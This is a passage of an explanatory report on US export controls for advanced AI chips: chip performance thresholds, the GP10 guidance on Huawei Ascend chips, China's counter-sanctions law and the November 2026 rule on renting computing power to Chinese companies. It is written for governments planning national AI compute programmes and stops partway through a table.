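# Export controls on AI chips and the exclusion of Chinese suppliers from allied computing programmes

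## What does a national AI compute programme buy, and who can supply it?

In a national AI compute programme, a government buys, subsidises or sponsors AI computing capacity for its researchers, companies or public services. The scarce part of that capacity is the AI accelerator, or AI chip, a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, sell most of the world's accelerators, and Huawei leads a smaller group of Chinese suppliers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may receive the most powerful chips, including those made in Taiwan and shipped without passing through American territory. Several American allies exclude Chinese suppliers from some public tenders. US export controls and a government's own laws therefore both limit which chips it can buy.

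### What the money buys

Buyers receive accelerators inside servers, which typically hold eight of them alongside ordinary processors, memory and storage. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of accelerators that exchange results many times a second, so the switches and cables between servers matter nearly as much as the chips. The buyer also needs software that turns a researcher's code into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's is called CUDA, AMD's ROCm and Huawei's CANN. Code tuned for one of them usually needs work before it runs well on another, so a programme's first choice of supplier makes it harder to switch in a later tender.

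A government can own the machines, as Britain does with Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that the American company HPE built with 5,448 Nvidia accelerators. Ownership gives the state control over who uses the machine but leaves it with the ageing hardware. A government can instead subsidise private operators. Japan's economy ministry, for example, paid part of the cost of accelerators for Sakura Internet, a domestic cloud company. A third option is to reserve capacity. The IndiaAI Mission contracts with private data centres for accelerator time and provides it to start-ups and researchers below cost.

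Who counts as the recipient under export law depends on the arrangement. If a state owns its machine, the chip seller has to check that state's identity and plans. If it rents, it receives no hardware, only remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre. The data centre's operator is responsible for the chips, and since November 2026 its other customers can matter too, because large rentals to Chinese companies may require an American licence.

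### From designer to data centre

Almost no company makes an accelerator from start to finish. Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others, usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC etches the circuits onto silicon wafers with machines from Dutch, American and Japanese toolmakers. A packaging plant then mounts the finished piece of silicon, called a die, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of that memory. Server builders, many of them Taiwanese, put the packaged chips on boards and into racks, and a data-centre operator supplies the building, electricity and cooling.

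| Step | American suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Alibaba | Rebellions, FuriosaAI (South Korea) |
| Chip-making tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | Naura, AMEC | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Foundry | Intel | SMIC | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron | CXMT, a newcomer | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea) |
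| Servers | Dell, HPE, Supermicro | Inspur, xFusion, Huawei | Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan), Eviden (France) |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent | Nebius (Netherlands), Nscale (Britain) |

The market is more concentrated than the table suggests. Most analysts estimated Nvidia's share of data-centre accelerator revenue in 2025 at 80% or more, though the figure depends on whether one counts Google's chips, which Google has mostly kept in its own data centres and rented out. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all foundry revenue at about 70% in the second quarter of 2025, against some 5% for SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry. TrendForce's figures include chips for phones and cars, so they understate how much the leading accelerators depend on TSMC. For the same quarter Counterpoint, another research firm, gave SK Hynix about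 62% of high-bandwidth memory shipments, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%. Memory shares change quickly, and these are more than a year old.

An "American" accelerator is usually made in Taiwan with Korean memory. American export law still applies when it ships from Taipei to, say, Almaty, because of how the law defines the items it covers.

### How an American export control works

The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Their basic requirement is that a supplier get a licence from BIS before exporting a listed item from the United States, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The duty falls first on whoever ships the goods, but buyers can face questions, delay or refusal as a result.

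Suppose a ministry in Kazakhstan orders servers with Nvidia H100 chips from a builder in Taiwan. The builder first looks up the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and a related code for servers that contain them. It then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and Mondaq (2023), a site that carries law-firm briefings, reported that exports to Kazakhstan and certain other countries needed a licence after the rules of October 2023. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the number of such countries at about 40 before November 2026, when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The builder therefore needs a licence for this order, though it would not need one on grounds of destination if the ministry were in Portugal.

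BIS can approve exports that require a licence, and each requirement has a review policy that indicates how likely approval is. Mondaq reported that under the 2023 rules, BIS presumed approval for most of the newly covered countries and presumed denial for Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. D:5 includes China, Russia, Iran and, by National Law Review's (2026) count, 19 others. The chip rules treat Macau the same way as D:5 countries. The group's membership changes. Mondaq's 2023 list included Cyprus, while the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) omits Cyprus and includes Nicaragua.

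Suppose instead that the customer in Portugal is the local subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. The supplier then needs a licence, because the rules classify a company by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, wherever the chips will be installed. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates this headquarters test to 17 November 2023 and reports that BIS restated it in guidance of 31 May 2026. A programme that subsidises private operators has to watch for this, because an operator with a Chinese parent cannot freely buy the American chips that its locally owned rival can.

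The Entity List, by contrast, names the companies and other bodies to which nobody may supply controlled items without an American licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019. A listing covers only the entities named. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed entities, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains. BIS suspended the rule that November after trade talks with China. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech*, a page from a service that summarises federal documents. The gap matters less for advanced chips, because the headquarters test already covers Chinese-owned subsidiaries, whether or not they are listed.

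The foreign direct product rule brings the Taiwanese server under American law. An item made abroad becomes subject to the EAR if it meets two conditions. It must be the direct product of certain American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. It must also be going to a place, person or use that the rule names. Hardly any advanced foundry runs without American tools or design software, so the first condition is nearly always met and the second usually decides whether the rule applies. Mondaq reported that the version BIS issued for advanced chips in October 2023 applied worldwide to chips going to or for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there. A separate version covers certain Entity List entries marked with a footnote. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and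 Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, foundries that make chips for two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries need an American licence before they ship under this version.

Buying servers from a European brand does not avoid American export rules if the accelerators inside are Nvidia's. BIS kept the worldwide rule for advanced chips in November 2026, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign-made 3A090 chip subject to the EAR remains so when it is built into a foreign-made board or server.

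Foundries face a heavier burden than other suppliers. When a foundry or packaging company ships a chip made on an advanced production process, BIS rules presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless the company shows otherwise. It can do this with a statement of the chip's performance from a designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as "authorized" because it meets conditions on nationality and reporting. It can also rely on who packaged the chip and on the finished chip's transistor count, which is limited to 30 billion in the basic case (an H100 has about 80 billion). In November 2026 BIS closed the transistor-count route for designers that are located in, or have a parent company in, the restricted country groups or the five newly added countries. The change affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that designers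 with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, and so need full approval. A government that hopes to fill its data centres with chips from a domestic start-up should check early whether the start-up is approved or authorized, because TSMC will check this too.

### Measuring a chip against the threshold

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a correction of February 2025 that reprints the entry:

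TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the trillions of operations per second listed on the data sheet, multiplied by the number of bits in each input.

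An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,800; National Law Review uses 15,832. At 8 bits, the chip performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. The formula includes bit length so that a chip gains no TPP by doubling its speed when the numbers are half as long. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises about 1,979 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, and the regulation counts only dense arithmetic.

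Huawei publishes less about its chips, which come in several grades. Figures for the Ascend 910B range from about 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, most commonly 320 trillion. The 910C combines two dies of that family in one package. Huawei engineers put it at 752 trillion in a 2025 paper on the company's CloudMatrix384 system, and outside estimates go up to about 800 trillion.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions, dense) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold |
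|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3.3 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | about 12,000 | 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 320 | about 5,100 | 1.1 |

The main threshold, in paragraph 3A090.a, is a TPP of 4,800. The paragraph also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a lower band: chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Neither paragraph covers chips with a TPP under 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. These numbers come from the February 2025 text, the latest full version of the entry that this report uses. National Law Review's account of the November 2026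 rule describes changes to the foundry presumption and to the destinations that need a licence, but none to these numbers.

All three chips in the table exceed the main threshold, but the 910B does so narrowly. Its slowest grade, at 280 trillion operations per second, would have a TPP of 4,480 and miss it, so whether that grade is covered would depend on the density test. At that TPP, a chip reaches the density threshold of 5.92 if its advanced dies total less than about 757 square millimetres, and outside estimates of the 910B's die are smaller than that. Even the slowest grade therefore probably falls under 3A090.a. The definition applies regardless of the designer's nationality, so a Huawei chip can raise a question of American law even for a buyer who has no dealings with an American company, as BIS indicated in guidance of May 2025.

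The original 2022 entry covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Nvidia soon sold China the A800, a version of an existing chip with a slower connection. In 2023 BIS therefore replaced the data-rate condition with a density test, which was meant to stop buyers from assembling the same power from many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just under both tests in paragraph b. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 anyway, by a letter to the company. A chip that falls outside the listed control can therefore still be restricted individually.

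Paragraph 3A090.c separately controls memory stacks with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre. HBM3, a common recent type, moves about 819 gigabytes per second through a stack of roughly 110 square millimetres, or more than 7 per square millimetre. The control applies to memory for Macau and D:5 countries and is aimed at Chinese accelerator makers, who would need to import it.

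The regulations measure a whole data centre by adding up the TPP of its chips. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed 12 million TPP, the level at which the November 2026 rule on rented computing applies. Isambard-AI, whose accelerators have the same peak speed as the H100, totals about 86 million. Even a modestly ambitious national programme is well above 12 million, but the rule counts only computing provided to companies from Macau and D:5 countries.

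### The controls from 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed licences on advanced chips for China and on certain goods for Chinese supercomputers.
- October 2023: BIS rewrote the chip thresholds, added the headquarters test and widened the licence area to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).
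- December 2024: BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and two more foreign direct product rules, which Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* summarises.
- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and the foundry presumption.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports, warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked a violation.
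- January 2026: BIS moved applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips to case-by-case review, under conditions set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).
- July 2026: the Commerce Department eased controls for the United Arab Emirates, according to a headline on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website.
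- November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted large-scale rental of computing power to Chinese companies, added the five new licence countries and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

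## Can a government outside China lawfully use Huawei's AI chips?

Most countries have no domestic law that stops a ministry from using Huawei's AI chips. The main obstacle is American law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security considers that Huawei and its suppliers probably broke the Export Administration Regulations in making its main AI chips, and that anyone who knowingly buys or uses one, in any country, also risks a violation. No court is known to have ruled on this position. China's commerce ministry has warned that helping to enforce it may break Chinese law.

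### General Prohibition 10

BIS relies on General Prohibition 10 (GP10) of the EAR, which forbids buying, selling, ordering, financing, storing, transporting, using or servicing a controlled item, among other activities, with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Unlike a licence requirement, GP10 still applies after the item has shipped, and it covers later recipients as well as the original violator. According to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), a missing authorisation "taints" the chip, so that any later sale, repair or use is also a violation.

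A tender can cause trouble before anyone signs a contract, because a companion provision also forbids negotiations to facilitate the dealings that GP10 covers (Lichtenbaum, 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*). Lichtenbaum, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, says BIS used to apply GP10 mostly to companies that had reported their own mistakes. A company that discovered it had exported an item without a licence could do nothing further with it until BIS's enforcement office granted a waiver.

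That changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia or Belarus in breach of the new controls, and the list grew to hundreds of entries. A company that serviced a listed aircraft could then hardly claim that it had not known.

### How BIS gets from a Chinese factory to a foreign buyer

On 13 May 2025 BIS applied the same technique to Chinese chips. Its three-page *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) sets out the argument.

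1. The chip meets the 3A090 thresholds, and the company that developed or produced it is based in China, Macau or another D:5 country, or has its ultimate parent there.
2. The designer probably used American software or technology, or the foundry used equipment derived from American technology. The foreign direct product rule then brings the chip under the EAR, even if a Chinese foundry made it.
3. The designer therefore probably needed a licence to send its design files to the foundry, and the foundry needed one to send the finished chips back. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, Huawei among them, would create a licence requirement of its own.
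4. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably violated the EAR before the chip reached any customer.
5. A customer who knows this and goes on to buy, use, finance or service the chip risks violating GP10.

On this argument, two transfers inside China, from Huawei to its foundry and back, are enough for a violation, whether or not Huawei then sells the chips to the foreign ministry. A licence for the ministry's import would therefore not undo that violation. Crowell & Moring add that none of the licence exceptions BIS has written for advanced chips applies, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

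BIS names three chips covered by this presumption, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but describes the list as illustrative and promises to update it. It threatens violators with imprisonment, fines, loss of export privileges and "other restrictions". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, sets the maximum for a criminal violation at 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil maximum is about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a $50 million order of servers could in theory bring a $100 million penalty. Losing export privileges can be worse than either. When the Commerce Department cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in April 2018, the company halted its main operations within weeks.

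BIS also asks buyers to confirm with the supplier, before doing anything that GP10 covers, that authorisation exists both for the transfer of production technology from designer to foundry and for the transfer of the chip from foundry back to designer or seller. For an Ascend chip, the buyer would have to ask Huawei to show that the US government licensed production that American controls are meant to prevent, and few buyers can expect a satisfactory reply.

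The only exemption is a narrow one for parties that obtain a chip solely for technical analysis or evaluation, such as destructive testing, to find out what an individual chip can do. BIS will not pursue them. A government laboratory could therefore take an Ascend 910C apart or measure its speed. It would be hard to argue that a pilot cluster that also served university researchers was solely for analysis or evaluation.

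### The press release and its correction

BIS announced the guidance in stronger terms than the guidance itself used. In the original press release, quoted in Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*, BIS described the guidance as stating that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls". In the guidance, BIS wrote only that using them "risks violating" those controls.

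BIS updated the release on 16 May, three days after first issuing it (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). The agency removed the words "anywhere in the world" but kept the guidance (Export Compliance Daily, *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei*, 2025). The release now refers to "alerting industry to the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs" (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

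Foreign buyers gained little from the correction. BIS withdrew its claim that every use is a violation, which its own legal argument had never supported, but the guidance still addresses "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad".

### Presumption and proof

BIS's May 2025 guidance interprets the EAR but did not amend it, so the agency would still have to prove a violation in a contested case. For a civil penalty, it would have to persuade an administrative judge that a violation was more likely than not. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove the violation beyond reasonable doubt and show that the defendant acted wilfully. A general argument about how Chinese companies design and make chips might be enough for a civil penalty, but it looks weak for a criminal conviction.

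The evidence that American export rules cover a Chinese chip is strongest for Huawei's. Since 2020 those rules have required licences for many foreign-made chips destined for Huawei, so BIS does not depend on the chip controls of October 2022 alone. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which needed an American licence to supply Huawei with such chips. Where SMIC made the die, BIS would have to show that the design or the production equipment relied on American technology. That is very likely today, but it will become harder to show if Chinese toolmakers replace more of the American machines. If a chip's Chinese designer, unlike Huawei, is not on the Entity List, BIS would have to rely more on the chip controls.

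It is odd that BIS presumes no licence was granted, since BIS issues the licences and knows which ones it has granted. A foreign ministry cannot look them up, because American law keeps licensing files largely confidential. It has to ask its supplier or rely on BIS's estimate of how likely it is that a licence exists.

The Russian aircraft are an imperfect precedent for the same reason. BIS listed specific aircraft that it had identified as flying into Russia or Belarus, whereas it inferred a violation for a whole class of Chinese chips from the way the industry works. A buyer's lawyer could fairly argue that the inference has to hold for the buyer's own chips, but would probably have to wait for an enforcement case to do so, because Congress exempted BIS's export-control decisions from most of the usual routes to judicial review.

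BIS has a stronger case on what the buyer knew. The EAR's definition of "knowledge", quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace*, covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is the case, and it allows BIS to infer awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. BIS used the phrase "high probability" in the guidance to describe the need for a licence, almost certainly deliberately. Lichtenbaum concludes that publication of the guidance effectively satisfies the knowledge requirement, so a company that cannot show authorised production may be liable. The law firm Freshfields compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence, except that the guidance addresses an entire industry.

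A buyer with contrary evidence, such as a copy of the licence, could argue that knowing what BIS believes is different from knowing that a violation occurred. That argument is much weaker for a buyer without such evidence. If this buyer asks Huawei for proof and receives none, a violation looks more probable, while deciding not to ask looks like wilful avoidance. Having bought the chips before May 2025 is not a complete defence either, because GP10 covers use as well as purchase and so still applies while the chips are running.

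### Ministries, contractors and banks

On paper, GP10 applies to a foreign ministry, since the EAR's definition of a "person" includes governments and their agencies. But a ministry would be hard to punish, because sovereign immunity would be an obstacle to prosecution and a fine would have little effect if the ministry had no assets within reach of an American court. State-owned companies have less protection. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held in a case against Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not shield such companies from criminal prosecution.

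Washington can also pressure a government without going to court. If the country needs licences for American accelerators, as five more countries have since November 2026, BIS can delay or refuse them. It can also place a state data-centre operator on the Entity List, which requires a finding that the operator threatens American security or foreign-policy interests, but not proof that it broke a rule. A government that wanted Ascend chips for one project and Nvidia chips for another would have to consider whether using the Ascend chips could endanger its supply of Nvidia chips.

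American enforcement can reach a government's contractors more easily than the government itself. A ministry that orders a thousand Ascend 910Cs also needs network switches, storage, software support, a company to assemble and run the system, and perhaps a loan. Freshfields lists data centres, cloud providers, hardware vendors, systems integrators, software developers, logistics companies and financial institutions among the businesses the guidance could affect. Many of them buy American goods, employ Americans or settle payments in dollars. GP10 expressly forbids financing the purchase, and a bank's American business may be worth far more to it than the loan.

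BIS has encouraged these companies to be cautious. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups they would treat most activities connected with a covered Chinese chip as raising a GP10 issue. On this view, a company would risk enforcement if it supplied any item for a third party to build into a server containing such a chip, or if it provided updates for software that runs on the server and supports the use of the chip.

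Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear. GP10 forbids dealings with the item involved in the violation, but a company that sells a network card for an Ascend server is dealing with the card, which was made legally. He would like BIS to set out its interpretation and legal reasoning in an official document. In the meantime, he suggests that American companies find out whether their customers use the chips and obtain confirmation of compliance from those that do. Few suppliers would want to test BIS's reading in court, so a foreign ministry with an Ascend cluster could lose support from American companies that have never sold it an accelerator, even if that reading would fail.

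Renting Ascend capacity from a Chinese cloud company may not avoid the problem. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale point out that the November 2026 rule makes a large exception to that advice. The advice also addressed only providers. It is an open question whether a customer who rents time on an Ascend chip "uses" it in the sense of GP10, and a cautious lawyer would assume that BIS considers this use.

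### The enforcement record and newer chips

As of late 2026, there is no publicly known case of BIS punishing a foreign user of an Ascend chip. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that no government had openly defied the guidance by September 2026, although Malaysia was then considering the 910C for a national project.

This record is weak evidence of what BIS would do if a government went ahead. Few Ascend chips have left China, so BIS has had few users outside China to pursue. Chinese companies run most of the chips, and on BIS's reasoning they too are probably violating GP10, but they are largely beyond its reach and many already face American restrictions. BIS also generally has five years to bring a penalty case, and each further use of a chip could count as a new violation. A ministry that took its first servers in 2027 therefore could not be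 confident of its position before the 2030s, when the hardware would be near the end of its useful life.

The same reasoning applies to newer Huawei chips that meet the 3A090 thresholds, even if BIS has not named them. Huawei's Ascend 950 line, which Stan describes as still in limited production, is not on the May 2025 list. Huawei announced that a 950 would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 1,000 × 8, or 8,000, well above the threshold of 4,800. The reasoning would also apply to comparable accelerators from Cambricon or Alibaba.

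The presumption does not cover less powerful chips such as the Ascend 310, which Huawei makes for cameras and factory equipment. The 310 performs roughly 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 160. GP10 could still apply if a buyer knew of an actual violation in the chip's manufacture, but BIS would have to establish that knowledge without the presumption.

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 strengthened part of the agency's argument about chips made since then. Holland & Knight report that certain advanced chips now need a licence, wherever the foundry sends them, if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. The US government is therefore even less likely to accept that a Huawei chip made after that date was produced and supplied in compliance with its export controls. BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the May 2025 guidance when it issued the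 rule.

### China's answer

The Chinese commerce ministry responded within two days. At a press conference on 15 May 2025, a spokesperson accused the United States of restricting Chinese chips on "trumped-up charges" (Export Compliance Daily, *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips*, 2025). On 19 May, the ministry said the measures were still discriminatory in substance despite the new wording of the press release (Li, *China Urges U.S. to Stop Undercutting Trade Talks with AI Chip Guidance*, 2025).

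Two days later the ministry warned companies that might comply with the American measures. A spokesperson said that any organisation or individual that implements the measures, or helps to enforce them, risks violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and other Chinese laws and will bear the legal liability (quoted in Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). The ministry also argued that the guidance deprives third countries of their right to develop advanced chips and artificial intelligence (China Daily, 2025).

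The threat has a basis in Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which forbids anyone to implement, or assist in implementing, another state's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. It also allows those harmed to sue in Chinese courts to stop the conduct and recover damages. Rules that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in March 2025 let government departments summon offenders and order them to change their conduct, as Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains. Neither text defines "implementing" or "assisting", so it is unclear whether a company breaks the law by writing American compliance terms into a contract, or even by carrying out a risk assessment because of the guidance.

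Geopolitechs found only one publicly known case under Article 12 up to that point. A Chinese company had built a floating oil-storage and water-treatment module for a European client, and the US Treasury then sanctioned the builder. The client withheld almost 100 million yuan, citing the sanctions. The builder sued in China, and the client eventually obtained a US Treasury licence and paid.

China has since begun to use related powers. On 2 May 2026 the commerce ministry issued its first order under its 2021 blocking rules, forbidding compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese refineries. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order binds Chinese people and companies, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign groups, and that violators face warnings and fines. Chinese parties can also use it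 as grounds to sue foreign companies. Two weeks later the justice ministry used a newer regulation, Order 835, to forbid any organisation or individual from assisting an EU subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment. That regulation arguably applies outside China. Neither measure concerned chips, but together they make the warning of May 2025 more credible.

### A buyer between the two laws

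BIS interprets American law as forbidding the purchase or use of the chip, while Chinese law forbids refusing it because of the American guidance. No Chinese law requires a foreign government to buy from Huawei. A ministry that prefers Nvidia because its researchers' code already runs on CUDA, or because Huawei cannot deliver in time, breaks neither law. The two laws conflict most sharply when the American guidance is the buyer's only reason for refusing and the buyer puts that in writing.

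A ministry that has not yet chosen a supplier is therefore in a fairly comfortable position. It can set requirements for performance, software and delivery, and record how well each bid met them. A tender clause excluding any product "subject to GP10" would achieve the same result but create more risk, mostly for bidders with business in China. Asking Huawei for proof of American authorisation, as BIS advises, is similarly awkward because Beijing could regard the request itself as assistance.

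Cancelling a signed contract is much riskier. If the ministry's integrator has ordered Ascend servers and then withdraws, citing the guidance, Huawei can argue that it has suffered the kind of loss that Article 12 covers. The European client in the oil-module case could get a licence from the US Treasury and pay, but the integrator would need a GP10 waiver from BIS, which has good reason to refuse. Beijing may not grant an exemption either. Debevoise note that companies can apply for exemptions from an order under the 2021 blocking rules, but Geopolitechs finds no waiver system in the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

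An integrator that went ahead with the order and then faced enforcement by BIS could argue that Chinese law had compelled it. American courts sometimes consider conflicts with foreign law, but Geopolitechs expects them to be unreceptive here because the US government would invoke national security. The argument would be even weaker for a company from a third country, which could have declined the work for commercial reasons before signing a contract.

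## What must a buyer accept to get American AI chips?

A ministry that buys Nvidia or AMD chips avoids the legal risk attached to Huawei's, but it must monitor who uses them. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre outside the United States has needed an American licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 Nvidia H100s provide. The limit applies even in closely allied countries, for as long as the chips are in use. In about 45 countries, the supplier also needs a licence to deliver the chips.

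BIS set the limit in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule released on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on publication three days later, and comments close on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain the licence they need to continue. Some press reports wrongly extend this period to companies in general. A separate 30-day allowance covers shipments that were already on their way. New sales and new Chinese tenants get no grace period, and companies must comply while comments are still open, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

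In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale take this wording as a sign that the US government was divided over whether to issue the rule. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term, but the chips it refers to are the same.

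### The limit on renting to Chinese companies

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could apparently rent H100s in Malaysia, even though they could not lawfully buy them. The new section 744.24 of the EAR targets such rentals. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP. The headquarters test determines which companies count as being from those countries. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

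Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a tenant over several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a single whole. A national programme that used one system to assign jobs to machines in three cities would probably count as one data centre. The EAR's *de minimis* rules can exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content from American control, but suppliers may not rely on those rules for products that contain these chips.

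A tenant with no Chinese owner can also count towards the limit. Holland & Knight report that BIS reads the words "for an entity" to cover a tenant that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in such training or supplies a Chinese company with models. An operator therefore has to know something about the companies its tenants serve.

The only exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The data centre must provide the computing power exclusively for that purpose, and the party relying on the exemption must report to BIS. A system that generates new content does not qualify. National Law Review explains that the rule also does not cover computing power rented inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. A Chinese company could therefore rent computing power from a data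 centre in Virginia without a licence, even in a quantity that would require one in Lisbon.

The rule leaves most of the checking to suppliers. To show that it did not know of a forbidden use, a supplier must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks and be able to give them to BIS. Those records must cover whether anyone in China, Macau or another D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that even when no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

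### A public cluster of 5,000 H100s

Suppose Portugal's science ministry buys 5,000 H100s for its universities and plans to rent 1,000 of them to companies. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the whole cluster has a TPP of about 79 million. That total does not trigger the rule, because BIS counts only the part of the cluster that Chinese companies can use. The limit for that part is 12 million, which 757 chips stay below and 758 exceed. The ministry could therefore rent about 15% of the cluster to Chinese companies without a licence.

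The share is smaller with newer chips because the threshold is a fixed amount of computing power. National Law Review calculated how many chips the threshold equals for several models, and the last column below applies its figures to a cluster of 5,000 chips.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Share of a 5,000-chip cluster |
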